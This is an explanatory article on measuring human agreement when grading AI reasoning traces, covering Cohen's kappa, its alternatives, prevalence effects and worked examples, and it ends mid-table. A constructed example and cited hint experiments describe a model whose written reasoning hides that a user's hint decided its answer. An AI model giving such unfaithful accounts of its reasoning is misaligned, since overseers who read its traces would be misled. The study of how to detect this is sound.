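# Cohen's Kappa and the Human Grading of AI Reasoning Traces

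## What are graders asked to judge in a reasoning trace, and why is their agreement measured?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. Researchers often ask people to grade these traces, for instance by marking each step as correct or incorrect, and then report how far the graders agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 1 when two graders agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Researchers tend to present a high kappa as a sign that readers can trust the grades, but how strongly it supports that trust depends on what the graders were asked to judge. A reader can often check from the text whether the reasoning is sound, but the text alone may not show whether that reasoning led to the model's answer.

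*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, divides what a grader sees into the query (the question plus any documents that come with it), the trace, and the answer that ends the trace. Most grading schemes also split the trace into steps, at sentence ends or blank lines. Some models start a new paragraph after every short remark while others put several inferences in one, so a step can contain a single claim or five. For this reason, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of mathematical solutions, used a language model to re-divide every solution before any person graded it.

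### What the grades are for

The best-known collection of human grades, PRM800K, was made to train another model. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built it for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which they trained a process reward model, a model that scores each step of a solution. A computer can check a final answer against the answer key, but the OpenAI team saw no simple way to automate checking the steps, so they hired people to label each step positive, negative or neutral. PRM800K holds 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Out of many candidate solutions to each test problem, the one the trained model scored highest had the right final answer 78.2% of the time.

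Labels on that scale are expensive, and later projects found substitutes. *MM-PRM* (2025), in its review of methods, describes letting a model continue many times from a given step and counting how many continuations reach the correct answer. This measures whether a step is promising, which differs slightly from whether it is correct, since a false step can be promising if the model tends to recover from it. Another option is to have a language model do the labelling while people audit a sample. For *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models that search for documents as they reason, the research team graded 50 sequences of steps by hand and agreed with the labelling model on 84% of the labels, a raw percentage that is not corrected for chance agreement.

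Benchmarks need human grades as an answer key. For *ProcessBench*, each solution went to three experts with doctoral-level mathematics, who looked for its earliest error. If they differed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth expert until three gave the same verdict. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never reached three matching verdicts, so the benchmark largely lacks the solutions that experts find hardest to grade. The remaining labels are still good evidence that steps are worth grading. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error in the grade-school set, compared with 51.8% in the hardest olympiad-level set.

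Researchers also use human grades to check automated judges, which are language models prompted to do the grading. The human sample can be small. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) compared a judge with human consensus on 24 cases, then ran it on more than 66,000 traces. Agreement among people serves as the standard for the judge. In *RFEval* (2026), kappa for spotting flaws in a trace was 0.700 between two people and 0.703 between a person and the automated judge, so the judge agreed with a person about as well as another person did. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which concerns the grading of answers, uses a formal test in which a judge counts as human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average, 0.801. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects that the human judgments behind such comparisons may not be valid. The objection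 seems right to me in principle, but how much it matters in a given study depends on what the people had to judge.

### Four judgments with overlapping names

Studies put at least four different questions to graders.

| Judgment | Question for the grader | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Are the steps true, or do the given sources support them, and does each follow from what precedes it? | correctness, validity, groundedness, context faithfulness |
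| Plausibility | How convincing is the trace to a reader? | persuasiveness |
| Trace-answer consistency | Is the final answer the one the written reasoning argues for? | reasoning-answer alignment, sometimes "faithfulness" |
| Faithfulness | Does the trace accurately reflect the process that produced the answer? | process faithfulness |

A constructed case shows how far these can come apart. Someone asks a model which city lies farther west, (A) Los Angeles or (B) Reno, and adds that they are fairly sure it is B. The model writes that Los Angeles lies at about 118 degrees west and Reno at about 120, that a larger western longitude means farther west, and that the answer is therefore B. The trace never mentions the hint. Suppose, though, that the hint decided the matter: without it the same model picks A, and with it the model would have picked B whatever longitudes it had written down. (Experiments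 with inserted hints have frequently produced answers of this kind, according to the review of earlier work in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).)

The trace is sound, since both longitudes are right and the conclusion follows from them. It is consistent, because it argues for B and the answer is B. Most readers will find it plausible, although someone who pictures Los Angeles on the Pacific and Reno in the desert may doubt it at first. It is not faithful, because the comparison of longitudes did not produce the answer.

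Small edits to the text would change some of these verdicts. If the model had put Reno at 125 degrees west, the trace would be unsound, but a reader who didn't check the longitude would find it just as convincing. If the same argument had ended in answer A, the trace would be inconsistent. Faithfulness can differ even when the text is identical. A second model could ignore the hint, work from the longitudes, and happen to write the same words, and its trace would be faithful, unlike the first model's. A grader who gives both traces the same faithfulness label must be wrong about one of them, and two such graders can agree perfectly while both are wrong.

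Conversely, a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. For example, a model that actually compared longitudes but had the wrong figure for Reno would write a faithful but unsound trace.

Consistency is the easiest of the four to turn into a clear task. Ovalle and colleagues removed the final answer from each trace and asked graders which of the multiple-choice options the remaining text supported, with "inconclusive" as another option. Graders did not have to say whether they liked the reasoning. Their agreement was κ = 0.7 on this question, compared with 0.39 when they judged whether the same traces were logically coherent. For the Reno trace, all graders would choose B and the trace would pass.

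Graders can also look for an explicit statement that a hint influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses an automated judge for this task that matched human labels on 80% of 100 cases. The instructions had to be narrow because a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. Graders can find such a statement by reading the trace, but determining whether an unmentioned hint had any influence requires comparing what the model does with and without the hint.

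The word "faithfulness" causes the most confusion because papers use it in different senses. Lee and Hockenmaier found that in the literature it most often means logical consistency with the query and the earlier steps, which is a form of soundness. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) built a benchmark in which graders label each step "faithful" or "unfaithful" according to whether the supplied documents support it, and they report κ = 0.82 for that label. They call this context faithfulness and distinguish it from whether a trace reflects the model's internal process. A reader who misses the definition could still take 0.82 as evidence that people can see what drove an answer, which the graders were not asked to judge. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a study of models that answer questions about images, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) use the word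 for agreement between trace and answer. They also state that they do not mean faithfulness to the model's internal process.

Some studies do ask graders about faithfulness itself. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) asks them to decide whether a trace reflects the model's internal reasoning process, and lets them answer "uncertain". Its instruction sheet lists gaps, contradictions, missing steps and after-the-fact justification as signs of an unfaithful trace. Graders can see gaps and contradictions in the text, but these are mostly failures of soundness. The Reno trace has none of these flaws, so a grader who followed the sheet carefully would probably call it faithful.

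### Why human judgment is the wrong test of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard statement of the problem for explanations of language-processing models in general. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they complain that many papers conflate the two. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not describe how the model reached it. The judge takes the explanation for the model's reasoning, and the defendant's liberty may depend on that mistake.

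Jacovi and Goldberg recommend that evaluations of faithfulness involve no human judgment of an explanation's quality. People "cannot judge if an interpretation is faithful or not", because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can supply labels of faithful and unfaithful explanations to learn from. People who are asked to judge faithfulness anyway report plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out comparison with human-provided correct labels, because an explanation of a wrong prediction can be perfectly faithful and such labels bring in what people think the model should have done.

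They extend the warning to a test that looks more objective, which is whether explanations help people use a model well. Suppose a system explains its outputs by highlighting words in the input, but it highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users will soon trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions will improve, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its output.

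Readers can find evidence against a trace's faithfulness by comparing it with the model's answer, so "cannot" is a little too strong if it covers everything a reader might do. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves describe a procedure in which people see only the input and the explanation and try to predict the model's decision. A mismatch counts against the explanation. The consistency task of Ovalle and colleagues is similar. If a trace argues for A and the model answers B, something the trace leaves out must have made the difference. A match is much weaker evidence in favour of faithfulness, as the Reno trace shows.

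A second reservation is that a chain of thought differs from one of Jacovi and Goldberg's main examples, in which a separate component writes text to explain a decision. That text has no part in making the decision, whereas a chain of thought normally comes before the answer and can influence it, because the model generates the answer with the trace in its context. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, nevertheless apply the distinction to chains of thought. I think they are right to, because a trace that could have influenced the answer may not have done so, and Jacovi and Goldberg ask for the same tests even of models whose designers call them interpretable by construction. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), restates faithfulness as the accurate attribution of causality to the model, so showing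 that a trace is faithful requires causal evidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, because every explanation simplifies and they expect none to be strictly faithful. Tests of faithfulness are also an imperfect alternative to human judgment. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test relies on a proxy, and the proxies can disagree.

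### Reliability, validity and the missing answer key

Psychologists who design tests have long distinguished reliability, which is how reproducible a measurement is, from validity, which is whether it supports the interpretation placed on it. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is highly reliable, because someone who steps on it five times in a row gets the same figure each time. But that figure is never the person's true weight, so the scale gives what the textbook chapter *Assessing the reliability of a measurement* calls a reliable but invalid measurement.

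The same scale is perfectly good for finding out how much weight someone has lost since last month, because the two kilograms cancel. Validity therefore belongs to a reading together with a use. The textbook chapter *Validity* quotes the professional standards for educational and psychological testing to this effect: what evidence and theory must support is the interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. Grades of reasoning traces work the same way. One set of labels may be valid as a record of which steps contain errors and invalid as a record of what drove the answers. (Nwadike and colleagues, like Lee and Hockenmaier, use "validity" for the logical correctness of a trace, which is a different thing.)

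Kappa between two graders measures reliability. Testing validity requires a criterion, an independent standard to compare the grades with. Some traces have one, because a computer can redo the arithmetic, run a formal proof through a proof checker or replay the model's tool calls. Nwadike and colleagues recommend such checks over judgments of plausibility wherever they are possible. Pham and colleagues write that no step-level ground truth existed for reasoning in ordinary prose before they built their own from human labels. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, people cannot provide a criterion for faithfulness.

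A research team without an answer key can still have a second person grade the same traces and count the matches. If two people who follow the same instructions keep giving different labels, the instructions are unclear or the task is too hard. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) is typical in this respect. Four of its authors sorted the parts of reasoning traces by function and marked the links between them, with two people on each trace. Their agreement exceeded 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, and the paper concludes that this validates the labelling scheme. The result supports the more modest claim that the categories are clear enough for different people to apply in the same way, at least when those people belong to the team that wrote the paper.

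*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, compared how three automated judges and three human graders scored the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning. The automated judges agreed with one another far better (alpha 0.41) than the humans did (0.09), but each judge's scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average of the human scores. The paper concludes that the judges are consistent with a shared model pattern and that reliability is not validity. The general point is right, but human agreement on comprehensiveness was so close to chance that the human average is a weak standard. The low correlations therefore don't show whether the judges or the humans were more accurate.

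## How is kappa calculated, and what does a given value mean?

The percentage of steps on which two graders agree can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two graders label steps independently and at random, each calling 90% of them "sound" and 10% "flawed". They will both say "sound" on 81% of the steps and both say "flawed" on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) uses this calculation to show that an agreement rate means little without knowing how often each grader uses each label. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 as a simple way to account for those frequencies.

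### Two tables with the same number of matches

Kappa compares the agreement that two graders reached with the agreement that their label frequencies would produce anyway:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement, pₒ, is the share of items to which both graders gave the same label. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the share on which they would match if each used the labels just as often but chose independently of the other. To find pₑ, one multiplies the two graders' frequencies for each label and adds the products. Kappa's numerator, pₒ − pₑ, is the agreement beyond chance, as Moons and Vandervieren (2023) explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories*. The denominator, 1 − pₑ, is the value the numerator would have if the graders always agreed. A kappa of 0.6 therefore means that the graders achieved 60%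 of the possible agreement beyond chance, not that they agreed on 60% of the items. A negative kappa means that they matched less often than chance would predict.

Here are two constructed sets of 200 steps, each graded by the same two people.

| | Balanced set | Set with rare flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders say "sound" | 90 | 178 |
| Both graders say "flawed" | 90 | 2 |
| Only grader A says "flawed" | 10 | 10 |
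| Only grader B says "flawed" | 10 | 10 |

In both sets, the graders match on 180 of the 200 steps, so pₒ is 0.90. In the balanced set, each grader uses each label 100 times, so pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and κ = 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. In the other set, each grader labels 188 steps sound and 12 flawed, so pₑ = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. Observed agreement exceeds chance by only 0.013 out of a possible 0.113, so κ is 0.11.

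The low value reflects real disagreement about which steps are flawed. In the set with rare flaws, at least one grader flagged 22 steps, but both flagged only 2 of them. If each grader had picked their 12 steps at random, they would have had 0.7 in common on average. A researcher who wanted a list of flawed steps would get largely different lists from the two graders. In the balanced set, each grader flagged 100 steps, and they had 90 in common.

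Both situations occur in practice. Among the *ProcessBench* solutions with correct answers, errors were rare at grade-school level but occurred in about half of the hardest olympiad-level ones, so equally skilled graders could get very different kappas on the two. Outside AI, *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) describes two examiners who rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53 of them. Since 52 of the 53 matches were "yes", κ was only 0.18. When the paper changed the matches to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" but kept the number of disagreements at seven, κ rose to 0.77.

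### Other coefficients for the same labels

Many researchers find it absurd that 90% agreement can produce a kappa of 0.11, and statisticians have proposed alternatives. Two of these keep Cohen's formula and change only the term for chance agreement.

With two labels, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets pₑ to 0.5, as if each grader used both labels equally often. The formula then reduces to 2pₒ − 1, which is raw agreement on a different scale. PABAK is 0.80 in both constructed sets.

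The statistician Kilem Gwet's coefficient, AC1, sets the chance term at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the graders flag. In the set with rare flaws, p is 0.06, the chance term is 0.113, and AC1 = (0.900 − 0.113)/(1 − 0.113) = 0.89. This is higher than the balanced set's value of 0.80.

Specific agreement measures agreement on one label at a time, without correcting for chance. For "flawed", it is twice the number of steps that both graders flagged, divided by the total number of flags from both graders. In the set with rare flaws, this is 4/24 = 0.17, so for a flag chosen at random from those 24, there is a 17% chance that the other grader flagged the same step.

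The last column below shows the values expected if two people each flagged 12 of the 200 steps at random.

| Coefficient | Balanced set | Set with rare flaws | Random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Specific agreement on "flawed" | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Specific agreement on "sound" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

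Graders who read nothing would score an AC1 of 0.87, so an AC1 of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks. PABAK has the same weakness. Neither coefficient is wrong, but each measure of agreement captures something different. PABAK measures how often the graders match, and it is high because they nearly always do. Kappa measures how well one grader's label predicts the other's, beyond what you could predict from how common the labels are. Specific agreement on "flawed" measures whether the graders find the same errors, and here they mostly don't. AC1 and PABAK are high despite this because the 178 easy matches on sound steps far outnumber the 22 steps on which at least one grader saw a problem.

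When both graders use "flawed" at the same rate, correcting specific agreement for chance gives kappa: (0.167 − 0.06)/(1 − 0.06) = 0.11. The result is the same for specific agreement on "flawed" or on "sound".

### The dispute over the "kappa paradox"

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described two paradoxes of kappa, and *QADI as a New Method and Alternative to Kappa for Accuracy Assessment*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, quotes both. In the first, shown in the table above, a large pₑ makes kappa low even though pₒ is high. In the second, kappa can be higher when the two graders use the labels at different rates, even though the number of matches is the same. Suppose that in the set with rare flaws all 20 disagreements went the same way, so that grader A flagged 2 steps and grader B flagged those 2 plus 20 more. Raw agreement would still be 0.90, but κ would rise from 0.11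 to 0.15.

That last table also shows how a low kappa can come from a difference in strictness. A flags so little that 0.15 is the highest kappa these two graders could have reached. Cohen recommended dividing kappa by its maximum in such cases, and here the ratio is 1. Silveira and Siqueira (2022) say in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* that researchers have largely forgotten this step. Clearer instructions about what counts as a flaw might bring A and B into agreement, whereas disagreement in both directions is probably harder to fix.

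Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, treats the first paradox as a defect. In his example, two raters classify 125 people. They both class 118 as positive and disagree on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's π, a statistic similar to kappa that pools the two raters' label frequencies, is −0.03. Gwet considers this the opposite of what intuition suggests.

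He argues that kappa defines chance agreement wrongly. Computing pₑ from all the labels assumes that graders might have guessed any of them, but graders know what to say about most items and guess only on some. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* makes a related criticism about skill. If two graders label most items positive because they correctly recognise that most are positive, they get no credit for it under kappa.

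AC1 uses a different model, which assumes that graders flip a fair coin on items they cannot decide. When at least one grader flips, they match half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items on which anyone flipped. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the graders use both labels equally often and close to 0 when they give nearly every item the same label. The chance term in AC1 is half of this, or 2p(1 − p).

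This approximation is the weakest part of the argument. Labels can split evenly without any guessing if half the steps really are flawed, and a lopsided split doesn't show that the graders were sure. The model also makes the strong assumption that a grader who isn't guessing is right, even about a long mathematical argument, so two confident graders can never disagree.

On the other side, Chmura Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda (2002), in *Kappa coefficients in medical research*, call one form of kappa the ideal measure of reliability for two-label judgments. This form, the intraclass kappa, is identical to Scott's π, and it equals Cohen's kappa in both constructed sets because the two graders flag equally often. Their answer to the paradox, which Moons and Vandervieren quote against Gwet, is that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a very homogeneous population. For example, a bathroom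 scale whose readings vary by half a kilogram from one weighing to the next can generally tell adults apart, but it is useless for ranking ten people whose weights lie within 200 grams of one another, even though every reading is nearly correct. Reliability in this sense depends on the things measured as well as on the measurement, and a set in which almost every step is sound gives graders little to tell apart.

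An example built on Gwet's own equations helps to decide between them. Suppose two graders are each right 95% of the time, on sound and flawed steps alike, and make mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of steps however common flaws are, but their kappa is 0.81 if half the steps are flawed, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. Gwet can fairly say that the graders are equally skilled in all three cases. But among 10,000 steps of which 100 are flawed, each grader will flag 95 of the flawed steps and 495 of the sound ones. Kappa is low because only 16% of the flags are correct. AC1 rises from 0.81 when half the steps are flawed to 0.89 when 1% are, so it is highest where the flags are least reliable.

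Vach and Gerke trace this behaviour to the formula. The quantity 2p(1 − p), which Gwet calls chance agreement, is also the probability that two independent graders with the same label frequencies *disagree*. As one label becomes more common, expected agreement rises and expected disagreement falls, so for the same number of matches kappa goes down and AC1 goes up. In their worst case, two raters each label 90% of the items positive and never agree on a negative, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 is useful for something else, but they accuse those who urge researchers to switch to it of "whitewashing" the deficits of two-label rating schemes. They are also unimpressed by Gwet's demonstration that AC1 has less bias than kappa, because he measures the bias against a true value defined within his own model.

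Silveira and Siqueira recommend the opposite. They computed ten coefficients for every possible two-by-two table with up to 68 items, more than a million tables, and ranked the G-index first and AC1 a close second. They argue that lopsided tables are normal in research, so a coefficient has to work on them. With two labels, though, the G-index is the same as PABAK, which is a rescaled count of matches. Such a measure was always likely to rank well, because the ranking depended partly on how well each coefficient fits intuitions about agreement.

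When reasoning traces are graded to find flawed steps, as they usually are, Kraemer and colleagues and Vach and Gerke have the stronger argument, because agreement on obviously sound steps carries little information. Such agreement can be more informative in other work. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives the example of aircraft engineers who tick defects on a checklist. Nearly all the boxes should stay empty, and two engineers who both leave a box empty may have confirmed something important, provided they both looked for the defect.

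Some users also want to know something that no chance-corrected coefficient measures. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* points out that a doctor may ask, "Is my diagnosis in agreement with that of my colleagues?" Raw agreement and specific agreement measure this directly. The safest report gives the full table of matches and mismatches, from which readers can calculate any coefficient. At a minimum, Menzner and Leidner recommend that researchers choose their main coefficient in advance and publish it with the observed agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. Choosing the main coefficient after seeing the results makes it too easy to pick the most flattering one.

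### Two studies from 2026 with skewed labels

*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example similar to the set with rare flaws. The software answers questions from a document, then uses a language model to check whether the retrieved passages support each statement in the answer. This tests the context faithfulness of answers; the study involved no reasoning traces. Two people independently labelled the same statements. The team chose only questions that the documents could answer, so unsupported statements were rare.

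| Document | Statements | Tool and graders: raw agreement | Tool and graders: κ | Tool and graders: AC1 | The two graders: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 90.1% | 0.257 | 0.885 | 0.604 |
| Policy brief on social media | 175 | 93.1% | −0.010 | 0.926 | 0.615 |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 77 | 90.3% | 0.303 | 0.887 | 0.749 |

Rehman and colleagues describe the agreement between the tool and the graders as very strong, based on the raw percentages and AC1. They attribute the low kappas to the scarcity of unsupported statements, though they acknowledge that the tool and the graders seldom flagged the same statements as unsupported. Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because the two graders judged the same statements and still reached kappas of 0.60 to 0.75 with each other.

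The coefficients published in the policy brief imply that the graders marked an average of 11 statements each as unsupported, with 7 in common, for a specific agreement of 0.64. They also imply that the tool marked only one of the 175 statements, which neither grader had marked. A tool that approved every statement without reading it would have matched the graders 93.7% of the time, slightly more often than the real tool did. For anyone who wants to catch unsupported statements, the informative figure is therefore −0.010 rather than 0.926, which is misleading.

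One kappa in the same study really is uninformative. For another label on the *Alice* material, one grader marked all 30 statements as supported and the other marked 29. The formula gives exactly 0 whenever one grader uses a single label and the other uses both, so one disagreement in 30 produced κ = 0. Had both graders marked all 30 as supported, kappa would have been undefined, because the denominator would be zero. The 0 doesn't show that the graders were careless. The sample contained almost nothing that could test whether they could spot an unsupported statement, and the AC1 of 0.966 on the same labels doesn't show whether they could either.

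In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label what each part of an AI agent's reasoning trace was doing, such as stating a hypothesis, reporting evidence or updating a belief. On the 25 traces used to check the labels, people agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, with an average PABAK of 0.853, and with the model 95.7% of the time. The paper concludes that the automated labelling performs within the range of human experts.

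The second number adds no information to the first, because 2 × 0.926 − 1 is 0.852 and the remaining difference is rounding. Cohen's kappa could be very different. At 92.6% agreement on a yes-or-no label, κ is 0.85 if each grader applies the label to half of the items, but 0.22 if each applies it to only 5%. This matters because one of the paper's main findings is that agents never update their beliefs in 71% of traces. Updates must then be fairly uncommon, and the finding depends on whether the labelling model detects them when they occur. Specific agreement on the "update" label would be better evidence of this than an overall percentage.

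### More labels, more graders and numerical scores

Cohen's kappa is for two graders who each give every item one label from an unordered list. Other designs call for a different coefficient.

*Weighted kappa*, which Cohen added in 1968, is for two graders and ordered labels. The positive, neutral and negative labels in PRM800K are an example, because "neutral" is closer to "positive" than "negative" is. The researcher assigns each combination of labels a weight between 0 and 1 and uses the weights to calculate both pₒ and pₑ. With linear weights on a three-point scale, neighbouring labels count as half a match and opposite ends as none. With quadratic weights, neighbours count as three quarters of a match. The choice affects the result, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper reports the weights.

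*Fleiss' kappa* handles more than two graders, as long as every item has the same number of labels. Its observed agreement is the share of grader pairs that agree. If two of three graders call a step flawed and the third doesn't, one of the three pairs agrees, so that step contributes 1/3. Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, so despite its name it extends Scott's π rather than Cohen's kappa. Pooling also allows different people to grade different traces.

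*Krippendorff's alpha*, which *ReasoningFlow* used, is the most flexible of the family. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows any number of graders, missing labels and any rule for how far apart two labels are, so it is suitable when graders skip items or mark several errors in one step. With complete data and a simple match-or-mismatch rule, it differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size. In the constructed set with rare flaws, alpha is 0.116 and kappa is 0.113, so switching to alpha does not solve the prevalence problem.

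The *intraclass correlation* is for numerical scores, such as a mark out of 100 for the quality of a trace. It estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from differences between the traces, rather than from differences between graders or random error. Some versions ignore a constant gap between a strict and a lenient grader, and others count it as disagreement. Here too, the value will be low if the population is homogeneous, that is, if all the traces are about equally good.

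A single kappa for many labels can hide how much agreement varies between them. Chmura Kraemer and colleagues see serious problems with every kappa for more than two categories, partly because the result may be incomplete or misleading. For example, graders might agree very well on arithmetic slips and hardly at all on unjustified assumptions, but a combined kappa of 0.6 would not show this. Calculating a separate two-label kappa for each category avoids the problem. Few papers give readers enough detail to do this themselves. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, makes the more general criticism that many studies use the wrong statistic or omit information readers need to interpret it.

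### Verbal labels for kappa

Papers often describe kappa values in words, usually taken from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Silveira and Siqueira compare that scale with two others, from the textbook authors Altman and Fleiss.

| κ | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | poor | poor | poor |
| 0 to 0.2 | slight | poor | poor |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | fair | fair | poor |
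| 0.4 to 0.6 | moderate | moderate | intermediate to good |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | substantial | good | intermediate to good |
| 0.75 to 0.8 | substantial | good | excellent |
| 0.8 to 1 | almost perfect | very good | excellent |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions in their scale were arbitrary and offered them as a useful guideline for practitioners, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. The disagreements between the columns illustrate this arbitrariness. The kappa of 0.39 that Ovalle and colleagues found for logical coherence is "fair" on one scale and "poor" on another. Versions of the Landis and Koch scale also differ on whether a kappa of exactly 0.80 is "substantial" or "almost perfect".

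A deeper problem with a fixed scale is that kappa depends on more than the graders' skill, including prevalence and the number of labels. Take two graders who are each right 85% of the time, with equally common labels and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones. Their kappa is 0.49 with two labels, 0.60 with three and 0.69 with ten. The graders are no more accurate with more labels, but they are less likely to match by accident, so the same accuracy gets a higher rating on the scale.

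The words make even less sense for other coefficients. Vach and Gerke object to using them for AC1, which is nearly always higher than kappa, often much higher. In the constructed set with rare flaws, "almost perfect" would describe two graders who agree on 2 of the 22 steps that either flagged. The words are harmless as shorthand if the number appears beside them and readers can see how common each label was.

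### How precise is a kappa from a small sample?

A kappa from a grading study is an estimate, and another sample of traces would give a somewhat different value. A rough standard error, which measures this variation, is

SE ≈ √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ)

where n is the number of items. For 50 items with pₒ = 0.9 and pₑ = 0.5, the square root is 0.042 and the standard error is 0.085. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the result is 0.80 ± 0.17, or anything from 0.63 to 0.97. With 200 items the margin shrinks to 0.08, because halving it takes four times as many items.

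The shortcut treats pₑ as known exactly, which is fine when the labels are balanced but overstates the uncertainty when they are skewed. For the 200 steps with rare flaws, the shortcut gives a margin of 0.37, while a fuller formula that lets pₑ vary gives 0.21. The fuller formula's interval still runs from −0.10 to 0.32, more than twice as wide as for the balanced set of the same size, because the estimate depends mainly on the 22 steps that at least one grader flagged. A study of rare errors therefore needs many more steps than a study of common ones to reach the same precision.

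Small differences between kappas usually mean nothing. In *RFEval*, the human–human and human–judge kappas differed by 0.003. With two balanced labels, each kappa would have a margin of error of about 0.04 even with 1,000 items, so the two are indistinguishable.

Published intervals can also be too narrow. The formulas above assume that the items are independent, but the steps of one trace are not. A grader who rejects step 3 will often reject the steps that build on it. Two hundred steps from ten traces therefore contain less information than two hundred steps from two hundred traces. Resampling whole traces at random and recalculating kappa each time gives a more accurate interval. Gwet shows in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the variance formula for Fleiss' kappa in several widely used packages, including SPSS, is not valid for confidence intervals.

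## Does agreement show that the graders are right?

Kappa compares graders with each other, not with the truth, but people often read it as a measure of accuracy. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) give the example of a manual for labelling dialogue utterances, which states that kappa is used to "assess labelling accuracy".

Agreement is good evidence that graders are right when their mistakes are unrelated. Two people who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items will then both be right on 64% of them and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, that figure is lower. The usual argument for trusting agreement is that there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right, so people who keep giving the same label are probably right. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) describe this assumption in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*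 and reject it as a general rule. The argument is weakest when there are only two labels, such as "faithful" and "unfaithful", because there is then only one way to be wrong.

### When graders make independent mistakes

Suppose two equally accurate graders look for flawed steps, and a share π of the steps is flawed. Each grader flags a share Se of the flawed steps (the sensitivity) and passes a share Sp of the sound ones (the specificity). Their mistakes are independent, so if you already know whether a step is flawed, knowing one grader's label doesn't help you predict the other's.

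Each grader flags a share q of all steps:

q = πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Both graders flag the same step with probability πSe² + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)². If they had flagged steps at random at the same rate, this probability would be q². Subtracting q² and simplifying leaves π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)², which is the overlap beyond chance. The most it could be is q − q², or q(1 − q), if both graders flagged exactly the same steps. When two graders flag equally often, kappa is the ratio of these two quantities:

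κ = π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)² / (q(1 − q))

If 100 of 1,000 steps are flawed and both graders have Se = 0.8 and Sp = 0.95, each grader flags 80 of the flawed steps and 45 of the 900 sound ones, 125 in total. On average, both graders flag 64 of the same flawed steps and about 2 of the same sound ones, an overlap of about 66. If each had flagged 125 steps at random, the overlap would have been about 16. The actual overlap exceeds this by about 51, and the largest possible excess is 109, so κ is 0.46.

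For the same two graders, kappa again falls as flaws become rarer:

| Share of steps that are flawed | κ between the graders | Correlation of a grader's labels with the truth | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.76 | 94% |
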